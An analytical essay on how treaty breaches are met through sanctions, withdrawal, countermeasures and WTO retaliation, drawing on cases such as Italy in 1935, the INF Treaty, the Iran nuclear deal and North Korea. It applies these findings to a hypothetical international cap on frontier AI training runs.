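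The cost to senders is usually small and short-lived, partly because most senders are much larger than their targets and can choose measures that spare their own firms. Felbermayr and colleagues therefore argue that even a 30 per cent chance of success may make sanctions worthwhile. An embargo between two economies of similar size would cost the sender more.

Sanctions can also be too slow. In the eight cases Pape counts as successes or possible successes, the result came an average of 14 months after sanctions began, whereas the training run in the earlier example took only four months.

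### Italy, 1935–36

The League of Nations sanctioned Italy for breaking a commitment it had accepted. Italy and Ethiopia were both members of the League, whose Covenant restricted their right to go to war and provided for economic sanctions against a member that went to war unlawfully. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the other members limited its access to foreign credit and banned the sale of military parts. Iacoviello calls oil the commodity that mattered most, but the members did not restrict it because they feared damage to their own economies and a wider war.

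This choice kept the damage to Italy small, and that damage is s in the earlier compliance condition, s(q + r − 1) > g. Mussolini's government reduced it further by stockpiling goods, sending exports elsewhere, imposing austerity and strengthening its ties with Spain. It also asked citizens to give their gold wedding rings to the state. Meanwhile, q was falling because League members found the sanctions harder to bear than Italy did. They eventually stopped enforcing the sanctions, and Italy kept Ethiopia without complying.

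An oil embargo would have raised s, but nobody can know whether it would have done so by enough. Italy had much to gain from the war, and the collection of wedding rings is the sort of patriotic response that Pape describes. The sanctions also affected Germany, which was not their target. According to Iacoviello, the prospect of similar measures led Germany to pursue economic self-sufficiency throughout the 1930s, which would have made later sanctions against it less effective.

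### Nepal, 1989–90

India had more success with Nepal. After Nepal bought anti-aircraft guns from China, India partly closed its border with Nepal. Nepal is landlocked and depended heavily on trade with India, so it had few alternatives. It lost about 4.6 per cent of its national product. Thirteen months later, King Birendra gave up power to a pro-democracy government, which agreed to consult India on defence and not to buy weapons from China.

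Pape calls India's pressure on Nepal the most substantial of his five successes, but he is unsure that the pressure caused the result. The case passes two of his tests, because India got what it wanted and the pressure came first. The third test is whether something else explains the result better. Nepal was in a domestic struggle over democracy, and the king fell after opposition leaders called general strikes in February 1990. The border closure had caused some discontent the year before, but Pape could not establish what part it played in the leaders' decision to call the strikes.

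This can fairly be called a partial success. The successor government yielded after the one under pressure had refused, as in Israel in 1992. A sender cannot count on a favourable change of government, and few countries are as exposed to a single neighbour as Nepal.

### Demands and commitments

In most of the cases in these datasets, the sender demanded something the target had never agreed to do, such as hold elections, release prisoners or change its foreign policy. The Global Sanctions Database leaves out sanctions authorised by the World Trade Organization, which are among the clearest examples of punishment for a broken promise. TIES includes them, but groups them with other kinds of trade disputes, for a total of 672.

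Sanctions should work better when the target has accepted the obligation. A state that signs a treaty has usually judged that keeping it is worthwhile, so g, its gain from persisting, should be smaller than when a foreign government demands something new. The treaty also sets out what the state must do to end the penalty. Other members have an interest in the same rule, which makes joint sanctions easier to organise.

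Selection works in the opposite direction. A state that breaks a treaty has often considered the likely punishment and decided to go ahead, much like a target that ignores a threat. Italy, for example, knew what the Covenant provided for when it invaded. A violator's circumstances may also have changed since it signed, making g larger. States that were easy to deter never broke the treaty, so they are missing from the list of violators.

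The recorded success rates therefore probably understate how well the prospect of sanctions protects a treaty, because they leave out the breaches it prevents. For a party already facing a deliberate breach, the rates could be too high or too low, and about one in three remains a reasonable first guess at the chance that sanctions will succeed.

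## What has leaving an agreement, or threatening to, achieved?

Sanctions succeed about one time in three, but nobody has calculated a similar figure for leaving. A state can nearly always leave an agreement. Whether it ends up better off depends on whether it wanted freedom from the rules, better terms, or a change in its partner's behaviour. Researchers have counted how often states leave and measured some of what they lose, but the evidence on what they gain comes mostly from individual cases.

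### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. But states had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent.

Many of these withdrawals were routine. States sometimes leave treaties that no longer matter, and under some labour conventions a state that ratifies the revised version automatically leaves the old one. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) focuses on the more contentious cases, in which one state left while the others remained bound. It counts 572 of these between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications, or about one for every 130.

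International organisations show a similar pattern. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) found 488 exits since 1914. About a fifth were exclusions, in which the other members suspended a state. The other 387 were withdrawals, three or four a year, with no recent increase. About half of the states that withdrew later came back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in the 1980s and again in 2018, and returned both times. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

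Few of these states seem to have been victims of a breach, so the figures are only an indirect guide for a state whose partner has cheated. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, most disliked their organisation's policies, its leaders or their own share of the budget. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from other members' or when their power was declining. A declining state has a reason to press its demands early, because it will have less to bargain with later.

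### Leaving as leverage

In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention because it thought the convention set far too low a limit on what airlines owed to passengers killed or injured on international flights. It cancelled the notice once it had obtained new liability rules.

The notice worked as a compellent threat partly because of its form. It set a deadline, which Schelling says compellence needs, and the United States would leave automatically unless it cancelled the notice. It could cancel without losing anything, so the other governments had little reason to doubt that it would stay if they made a concession. Helfer's count omits the episode because the United States never left, and it omits all other successful threats of this kind for the same reason.

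In 2018, President Trump also threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what national postal services pay one another. He won lower costs for the United States, particularly in comparison with China, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

States can also get their way by leaving together. At the end of the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which had given developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization. Other governments had to accept all the new rules or remain in a treaty that the two largest markets had left.

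Few states could do the same, because a threat to leave works only if the other members fear the loss. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations and found that losing an average member made no clear difference to whether an organisation survived. When a founding member left, the risk of collapse rose. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation was more likely to survive. Their case studies suggest that the organisation often reformed, that the powerful member sometimes returned, or that the remaining members became more united.

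Other members also have good reason to suspect that a threat to leave is a bluff. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of these threats. Some of the other 90 per cent may have failed too, since a government may drop a threat that has achieved nothing. In the sanctions data, senders carried out 58 per cent of the threats that failed. Failed threats to leave would match that rate only if about 83 of every 100 threats to leave succeeded, and there is no evidence of a success rate close to that.

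Most of these threats were attempts to get new terms. Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO was closer to enforcement, because the allies had agreed in 2014 to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence and many had not done so. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say the allies increased their spending faster after the threat. But the allies had other reasons to spend more, including Russia's war in eastern Ukraine, so the threat may explain only part of the change.

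### What leaving costs the state that leaves

To measure how much leaving a treaty harms a state diplomatically, Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty on its own. In each case, he compared the remaining members with similar states that had never belonged to the treaty, counting how many of the departing state's other treaties each one joined.

Over the seven years after the withdrawal, the members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the comparison states did. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. The 25 or so members of a typical treaty made about 339 such ratifications in seven years, instead of the 368 they would otherwise have made.

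When a state left an economic or security treaty, the other members became less willing to join treaties with it on other subjects. The effect was larger when a major power left. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, although they knew about the withdrawal. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages a state's relations with the remaining members more than its general reputation for reliability.

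Other states may cooperate less with a state that leaves an agreement, but only for a time. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of the NATO agreement that governed allied forces on its soil. President Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still demanded more from France in the negotiations that followed, to punish it. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until de Gaulle's death in 1970, and were back to their earlier rate by 1972.

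Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, find other losses of reputation. States that leave an organisation receive worse political risk ratings, lose some investor confidence and are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The material losses from leaving economic organisations, which the two researchers could measure consistently, were limited on average. One reason they give is that states choose which organisations to leave and can often find substitutes for the benefits. A state that depended heavily on an agreement could lose far more than the average.

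None of these figures is specific to states that left because a partner had cheated. Schmidt's data come from UN records, which do not show why a state withdrew. He expects other states to react less harshly when they consider a withdrawal legitimate, so an aggrieved party might lose less than 7.9 per cent if the other members believe its accusation. If they do not, they may blame it for breaking up the agreement.

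Leaving can also benefit the members that stay. Schmidt finds in a later article that a withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty concerned, because the remaining members have to adapt it to keep cooperating. But it slows reform of other treaties, because the damaged relations make those negotiations harder.

### How easy should leaving be?

Negotiators can decide how hard a treaty will be to leave. Helfer argues that an easy exit attracts more members and makes them more willing to accept deep commitments. But once the treaty is in force, members may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Their partners, expecting this, invest less in meeting their own obligations.

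*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (Richardson and Stähler, 2018) is less favourable to deep agreements, which in its model produce larger joint gains but are more likely to break down. Two countries agree, for two periods, on how much weight each will give the other's welfare when it sets policy, from none to as much as it gives its own. The greater the weight, the deeper the agreement. In the second period, each country learns how much its own government stands to gain from a given policy, and may leave if the agreement has become too burdensome.

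An example with invented numbers shows why full cooperation is then never the best choice. Suppose full cooperation is worth 10 per period to the two countries together, and a slightly looser agreement 9.9. The difference is small because joint gains level off as cooperation approaches its maximum. Suppose also that the chance of one country leaving before the second period is 40 per cent under full cooperation and 36 per cent under the looser agreement, and that the gains disappear if it leaves. Over the two periods, full cooperation is worth 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 on average. The looser agreement is worth 9.9 + 0.64 × 9.9, or about 16.2.

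Richardson and Stähler find that the best agreement between two countries is deep enough to carry some risk that one of them will leave. This risk is usually a reason to cooperate less deeply, but when it is already large, more uncertainty about the future can make deeper cooperation worthwhile.

They seem to contradict Helfer, but their model leaves out his concern that governments may refuse an agreement for fear of being trapped in it. The countries in the model compensate each other with payments when they sign, so none refuses for that reason. Many governments do have that fear, and an exit clause may persuade them to promise more. If so, easy exit could deepen the commitments of hesitant states while making the most ambitious agreements less durable. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide which effect matters more.

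Most exit clauses require advance notice, and some also bar withdrawal for the first few years. Arms control treaties often add a condition. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, allowed a party to withdraw only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and required it to say what those events were. But each party could judge for itself whether the condition was met, so the clause did little to restrict withdrawal.

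States may leave a treaty even if it has no exit clause. Helfer describes how Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's treaty had an exit clause. All of them returned within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat their absence as a pause in membership.

### The INF Treaty

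The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia inherited the Soviet obligations but came to dislike them. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles and podcasts from 2007 onwards, Russia's defence minister had raised with his American counterpart the possibility of leaving by 2005, and Russian officials questioned the treaty again in 2007. In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had violated the treaty. The dispute was mainly about a new Russian cruise missile.

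Five years of American complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that Russia could save the treaty by destroying the missile that violated it. Russia denied the violation and kept the missile, and the treaty ended that August.

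Until August the notice was coercive, since the United States offered to stay if Russia complied. The threat had little chance of working. A threat to leave deters a partner only if the partner would be worse off without the agreement, and Russia had been considering doing without this one for more than a decade. The Warsaw notice, by contrast, had been aimed at governments that wanted the United States to stay.

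Leaving freed the United States to build and deploy the same class of missile, which complaints and sanctions could not have done. Whatever Russia did, the United States could also now respond to China, which had a large arsenal of such missiles and had never been bound by the treaty.

The United States has made little use of this freedom in Europe. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced plans to station ground-launched long-range weapons in Germany from 2026. Fair Observer's *Filling the European Capability Hole Left by American Decisions* reports that President Trump cancelled the deployment, leaving European governments worried that Russia's missiles out-range their own. *Германия берет дальнобойность в свои руки*, an August 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that Germany agreed in July to buy Tomahawk missiles and ground launchers from the United States instead.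 Germany expects them by the end of the decade, more than ten years after the treaty ended.

In return, the United States gave up the legal ban on Russia's missiles. The ban was worth less than it would have been with an honest partner, because Russia was already breaking it. But a state hiding a violation has to limit what it deploys, and Russia no longer has to hide these missiles. It has since placed a newer intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, in Belarus. Nobody knows whether Russia would have done this under the treaty, but it would have had to leave first or commit a second, much more visible breach.

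The United States could have had much of the same freedom by suspending the ban for as long as Russia broke it, since international law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by its partner. Russia would then still have had a treaty to return to. But new missiles take years to develop and need bases in allied countries, and legislators and allies may be reluctant to pay for weapons that they would have to scrap if Russia complied.

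### The Iran nuclear deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal. In May 2018 the United States left anyway and reimposed its own sanctions. It wanted stricter terms, including some on Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, so it was a dissatisfied member rather than the victim of a breach.

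Leaving the Iran nuclear deal let the United States reimpose sanctions that the deal had lifted. It could not have done this within the deal, since there was no violation to punish. The sanctions did not produce stricter terms. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in stages, saying it would reverse these steps if it received the promised sanctions relief. It eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons.

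The other members stayed in the agreement after the United States left. They expressed disappointment that the United States had failed to meet its obligations and confirmed their own commitment. Governments outside the agreement, such as Japan and Australia, responded more mildly, which fits Schmidt's finding about who resents a withdrawal.

The United States also lost the deal's enforcement tool, known as "snapback". Any member of the deal could allege a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member of the Council could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not stop the sanctions from returning. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the request because the United States had left the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom,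 which had stayed, used it in 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution behind the deal was due to expire.

By then the United States and Israel had turned to force. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian site's text of the IAEA's latest report, describes the events. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had failed to meet its separate obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It agreed to new inspection procedures that September but declared that agreement void in November.

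A larger war followed. According to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took hold on 8 April. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that gave them until 17 August to negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions, but they failed to reach a deal.

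The inspectors now know far less than they did under the deal. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost daily (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*), but they have not been back to the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the agency could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent were, or rule out that some had been diverted. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to readmit the inspectors (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack.

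The restored UN sanctions have not changed Iran's position either, partly because the major powers disagree about whether they are in force. Iran holds that they lapsed when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026), and Russia calls the snapback illegal. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries blocked the experts who were to monitor the sanctions, then vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate in September 2026. The United States is now seeking a separate monitoring body (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The snapback let the sanctions return without a veto, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them.

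This is a poor test of what the snapback could have achieved in better conditions, because by the time the Europeans used it, Iran had lived under American sanctions for seven years and its nuclear sites had been bombed. Also, no one can show that Iran would have kept to the deal if the United States had stayed. Some of the limits were due to expire anyway, after which Iran might have lawfully resumed large-scale enrichment.

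The American exit did weaken any later assurance to Iran, which had complied and lost the promised relief anyway. Al-Ahed's *عراقجي* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the lack of trust the main obstacle to negotiation and said that the United States had broken both the 2015 deal and the June memorandum. An Iranian minister has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but he is right about the 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018. He also said that talks could resume on the basis of the memorandum if the United States showed that it was serious.

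## What does international law allow an injured state to do?

A state that stops keeping a treaty because its partner broke it first commits a second breach unless it has a legal ground for stopping. There are two main grounds. Under the law of treaties, the other parties may suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach. Under the law of state responsibility, an injured state may take a countermeasure, which means temporarily breaking an obligation of its own to bring the violator back into compliance.

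A state can impose many sanctions even if the target has broken no obligation. The International Law Commission (2007), the UN body of jurists that drafted the rules on countermeasures, distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. A state may end voluntary aid, restrict diplomatic contacts or impose an embargo at any time, unless it has promised the target not to. If state A has no trade agreement with state B, it can stop selling chips to B without proving a breach. But members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban exports to one another, with exceptions that include national security, so a chip embargo between two members may need a justification.

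### Suspending or ending the treaty

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to a "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty caps the size of training runs, exceeding the cap would qualify, but filing a report a week late probably would not. The other parties' options then depend on how many of them there are.

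| Who responds | What they may do |
|---|---|
| The other party to a two-party treaty | Suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part |
| All the other parties to a many-party treaty, acting unanimously | Suspend or end it, either towards the violator alone or among everyone |
| One party that the breach specially affects | Suspend it between itself and the violator |
| Any other party, if the breach radically changes everyone's position | Suspend its own participation, towards all parties |

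The last row suits disarmament treaties, where each party's restraint depends on everyone else's. If a leading AI power broke a cap agreed by ten states, each of the other nine could plausibly claim this right. Their claim would be weaker if the violator were a small state whose training run threatened nobody's position.

Under Article 60, one party can suspend a multilateral treaty but cannot end it alone. Expelling the violator requires all the other parties to agree, so a single ally of the violator could block it. A treaty can set a lower threshold, because its own rules on breach take priority over Article 60.

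A state using Article 60 must notify the other parties in writing and, except in cases of special urgency, wait three months for objections. State A would need that exception against a training run that finishes in four months. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach but acts as though the treaty were still operating normally can lose the right to invoke the breach. A government that decides to tolerate a violation for now should therefore at least protest.

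### Leaving on other grounds

A state can also leave without accusing anyone. Article 54 allows withdrawal on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. The required notice is often six months or a year, according to *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019). *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) cites a random sample of 142 agreements in which 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none.

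Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that says nothing about withdrawal unless it can show that the drafters meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give twelve months' notice. This rule was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the jurists who prepared the convention, had wanted to list the treaties that states could leave, such as trade agreements and alliances, and those they could not, such as boundary and disarmament treaties. A cap on training runs looks most like a disarmament treaty, but lawyers could argue it either way under the rule that states adopted. Negotiators would do better to write an exit clause than to rely on Article 56.

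Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. The Netherlands used this ground in 1982 to suspend an aid treaty with Suriname after Suriname's military government cracked down on its opponents. Parties to an AI treaty could hardly claim not to have foreseen rapid technical progress, since it would be their main reason for signing.

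A government also needs authority under its own constitution to withdraw from a treaty. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the executive's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court was unconstitutional, and the government revoked the notice. A partner that expects such a ruling has less reason to take a threat of withdrawal seriously.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. The injured state (A) still owes the breaching state (B) whatever it owed before, but is excused from performing until B puts things right. Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, adopted in 2001, set conditions on this excuse. A may use it only to make B stop the breach and repair the damage, never to punish B. Article 53 requires A to lift the measure once B has done both, which turns the assurance that Schelling thought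 every threat needs into a legal duty. B may still doubt that A will comply, because often no court is available to enforce that duty.

Before acting, A must call on B to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement if delay would defeat the purpose, for example if B could move its money out of A's banks before A froze it. If B has stopped the breach and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, A must suspend its measures, unless B is obstructing the court. A may never use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the safety of B's diplomats. If A was wrong about the breach, it becomes the violator, so false alarms are even more dangerous than in the earlier models.

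Countermeasures must also be proportionate, but they need not match the breach exactly. In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on its flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost Air France more than Pan Am was losing, but an arbitration tribunal accepted it because the dispute also involved a principle that mattered to American aviation policy as a whole.

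Czechoslovakia was less successful. It had agreed with Hungary to build dams on the Danube, and when Hungary refused to complete its part, Czechoslovakia diverted the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

A state choosing between effective measures should pick one it can reverse. This counts against answering B's oversized training run with another, because the new model would remain afterwards. But the commission also considers a measure more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach, or a closely related one, and this favours a matching run. The two conditions may therefore conflict for AI.

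In a ten-state treaty, a matching run by A would also break A's promise to the eight partners other than B, the violator. A owes its restraint to all nine, and a countermeasure excuses A only towards B. To exceed the cap lawfully, A would have to rely on Article 60, in particular its rule for breaches that change every party's position. An embargo avoids this problem because A can direct it at B alone.

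A countermeasure is meant to coerce, while ending a treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention is a form of exit. Suspending a treaty under Article 60 is coercive only if the injured state offers to resume it once the violator complies, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. The Convention forbids the parties to obstruct the treaty's resumption during a suspension, but Article 60 does not require the injured state to resume the treaty when the violator complies. The injured state can therefore let a suspension become a permanent exit without breaching that article.

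### Countermeasures by states that suffered no direct injury

Suppose that C belongs to the same treaty as B but has lost nothing from B's breach. Under Article 48 of the commission's rules, C may demand that B stop its breach if the obligation protects a collective interest of the members. Any state may make the same demand if the obligation is owed to the whole international community, as the ban on aggression is. Governments disagree about whether C may also break its own obligations to B to enforce that demand.

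In 2001 the International Law Commission found only scattered examples of states taking countermeasures over breaches that had not injured them. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed trade sanctions at Britain's request. In 1998 European governments banned flights by Yugoslav airlines over the crisis in Kosovo. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, which Britain first planned to give, but it then stopped the flights at once. It gave a political rather than a legal justification, saying that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice "on moral and political grounds". During the drafting, China had objected that a right for uninjured states to take countermeasures would give powerful states another pretext for pressure. The commission left the question open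 in Article 54, which preserves whatever right uninjured states may have to take "lawful measures".

Support has grown since, and Schack quotes statements by Denmark, Ireland and Costa Rica that accept collective countermeasures in some circumstances. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question pressing. The G7 countries froze $280 billion of Russian state assets, and *From Deep Freeze to Seize* (Buatte, 2026) makes a legal case for confiscating them. A freeze is easy to reverse, but confiscation is meant to be permanent, so it is harder to reconcile with the commission's conditions. EU governments were unsure enough of the law to request *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022) from the European External Action Service. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) concludes that there is not yet enough evidence of a right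 to take collective countermeasures.

The dispute should matter less for a cap on training runs than for a human rights treaty. Article 42 also counts a state as injured if the breach radically changes the position of every party, so after a serious violation every member might be entitled to take ordinary countermeasures.

### Retaliation authorised by the World Trade Organization

WTO members have given up the right to decide for themselves when to retaliate. A member that wins a case must give the loser time to comply and then ask the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body for permission. It may withhold trade benefits only until the loser complies, and only up to the level of the trade it is losing. If the two sides disagree about that level, arbitrators set it.

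General international law may not let a state bypass this procedure. *Countermeasures*, a collection of the commission's commentary and later rulings, includes a 2005 case in which Mexico defended a tax on soft drinks as a way to make the United States obey a separate trade agreement, NAFTA. A WTO panel rejected the defence. The European Communities, a third party in the case, called it a difficult question whether countermeasures can ever excuse a breach of WTO rules.

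Limiting retaliation to equivalent harm ties the penalty to the victim's loss instead of the violator's gain. Suppose B's illegal tariff is worth 4 to B and costs A 3. Equivalent retaliation takes about 3 from B, so B keeps the tariff even if it is certain that A will retaliate and will stop once B complies. That may be tolerable in trade because, as Downs explained, governments wanted room to break the rules under extreme domestic pressure. It would work badly for a safety rule, since a dangerous training run may cause no measurable loss until something goes wrong.

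The retaliation a small state is allowed may also be too small to influence a large one. After Antigua won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, it asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, which is far too little to change American policy.

The organisation may still help a complaining state by restraining its demands. *Coercive Trade Policy* (Anesi and Facchini, 2019) models a dispute in which the complaining government knows how strongly its industries press for protection, but its target does not. If the government acts alone, it demands too much in order to look resolute, and the target refuses. If it has to use the organisation, the expected ruling limits what it can usefully demand, and the target accepts a moderate request. If it can choose between the two, it again gets nothing, because going to the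 organisation would make it look weak.

This agrees with earlier studies that found governments conceded less often when the United States acted alone than when it used the world trade system. But unilateral pressure fails less often than the model predicts. In Drezner's data, the United States got its way in about half the trade-barrier disputes it pursued under its own laws.

A government that loses before a WTO panel can block authorised retaliation by appealing. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The appealed ruling therefore never becomes final, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case that the European Union brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. If a violator is willing to do the same, q, the chance of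 an authorised penalty, is close to zero.

Some WTO members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. The Union also passed a law in 2021 that lets it retaliate against a state that blocks a case by appealing. The law resembles the International Law Commission's rule that countermeasures become available again when the violator does not take part in dispute settlement in good faith. But WTO members promised to ask permission before retaliating, and it is unsettled whether the commission's rule applies to them. Anesi and Facchini's model suggests that if more governments follow the Union's example, complaining states will go back to making excessive demands.

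### Outcasting

The WTO imposes no tariffs itself and relies on its members to withhold benefits from the violator. Hathaway and Shapiro treat this as a leading example of outcasting, in which a legal system denies lawbreakers the benefits of membership. They argue that a legal system can work this way, as medieval Iceland's did without any public force to carry out its judgments. This is their reply to the old objection that international law is not really law because it has no police.

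Outcasting requires a benefit that the members can withhold. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol cannot withhold the ozone layer's protection, which reaches every country, so they refuse to trade the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. A state that left would lose that trade, whereas Canada escaped the Kyoto penalty by leaving. But the threat is weak against a government that wants little from the other members.

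### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea was such a government, and it tried to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty before anyone could judge it. It had promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice, under a "supreme interests" condition like the one in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal.

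The notice period gave others time to respond. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider withdrawing. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

In January 2003, during a new dispute, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun and then suspended in 1993. But a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, and if the suspension amounted to revocation, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether or when it left. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested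 its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Helfer argues that holding states responsible for violations they committed before leaving a treaty deters opportunistic withdrawal. This should deter a government that fears a claim for compensation, but North Korea mainly wanted to get rid of inspectors, and a valid withdrawal would end its duty to admit them.

Negotiators can make it harder for a state to escape its obligations by withdrawing from a treaty. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice of withdrawal while at war remains bound until peace is concluded. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. A similar clause could keep a departing state under inspection until the other parties had resolved any accusation against it.

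### Lawful responses to one breach

Suppose finally that ten states have signed the training cap, that B exceeds it, and that the treaty contains an exit clause but no penalties. The other members have these lawful responses, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Any member can protest, demand that B stop and ask for guarantees that it will not do it again.
2. Any member can use retorsion, for instance by ending voluntary aid or stopping chip sales that it never promised to continue. It needs no proof of a breach.
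3. An injured member can take countermeasures, such as suspending B's rights under a separate trade or aviation agreement, if it meets the commission's conditions. If both belong to the WTO, trade measures may also need that organisation's permission. A member without an injury of its own would be on disputed ground.
4. A specially affected member can suspend the cap between itself and B. If the breach radically changes everyone's position, any member can suspend its own participation altogether and start a large run of its own.
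5. The other nine can exclude B, if they all agree.
6. A member can withdraw under the exit clause, or the nine can unanimously end the treaty.

A does not have to try these in order. It could protest, stop chip sales and give notice of withdrawal on the same day. None of these steps would entitle A to bomb B's data centre, although some draft AI treaties provide for armed enforcement. Under the UN Charter, A could use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

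## How could a treaty limiting AI be enforced against a state that breaks it?

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day), so no government has had to enforce one. Presidents Xi and Trump agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies when they met in Washington in September 2026, but not on a slowdown, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The evidence therefore consists of models of enforcement, draft treaties and American experience with controls on chip exports.

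Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if they are right, each government would want to know before signing what it could do if the other cheated.

### Why leaving is a weak remedy

If state A responds to state B's breach by leaving the treaty, both return to the race they signed it to avoid, and A still bears the shared harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten everyone wherever it was built.

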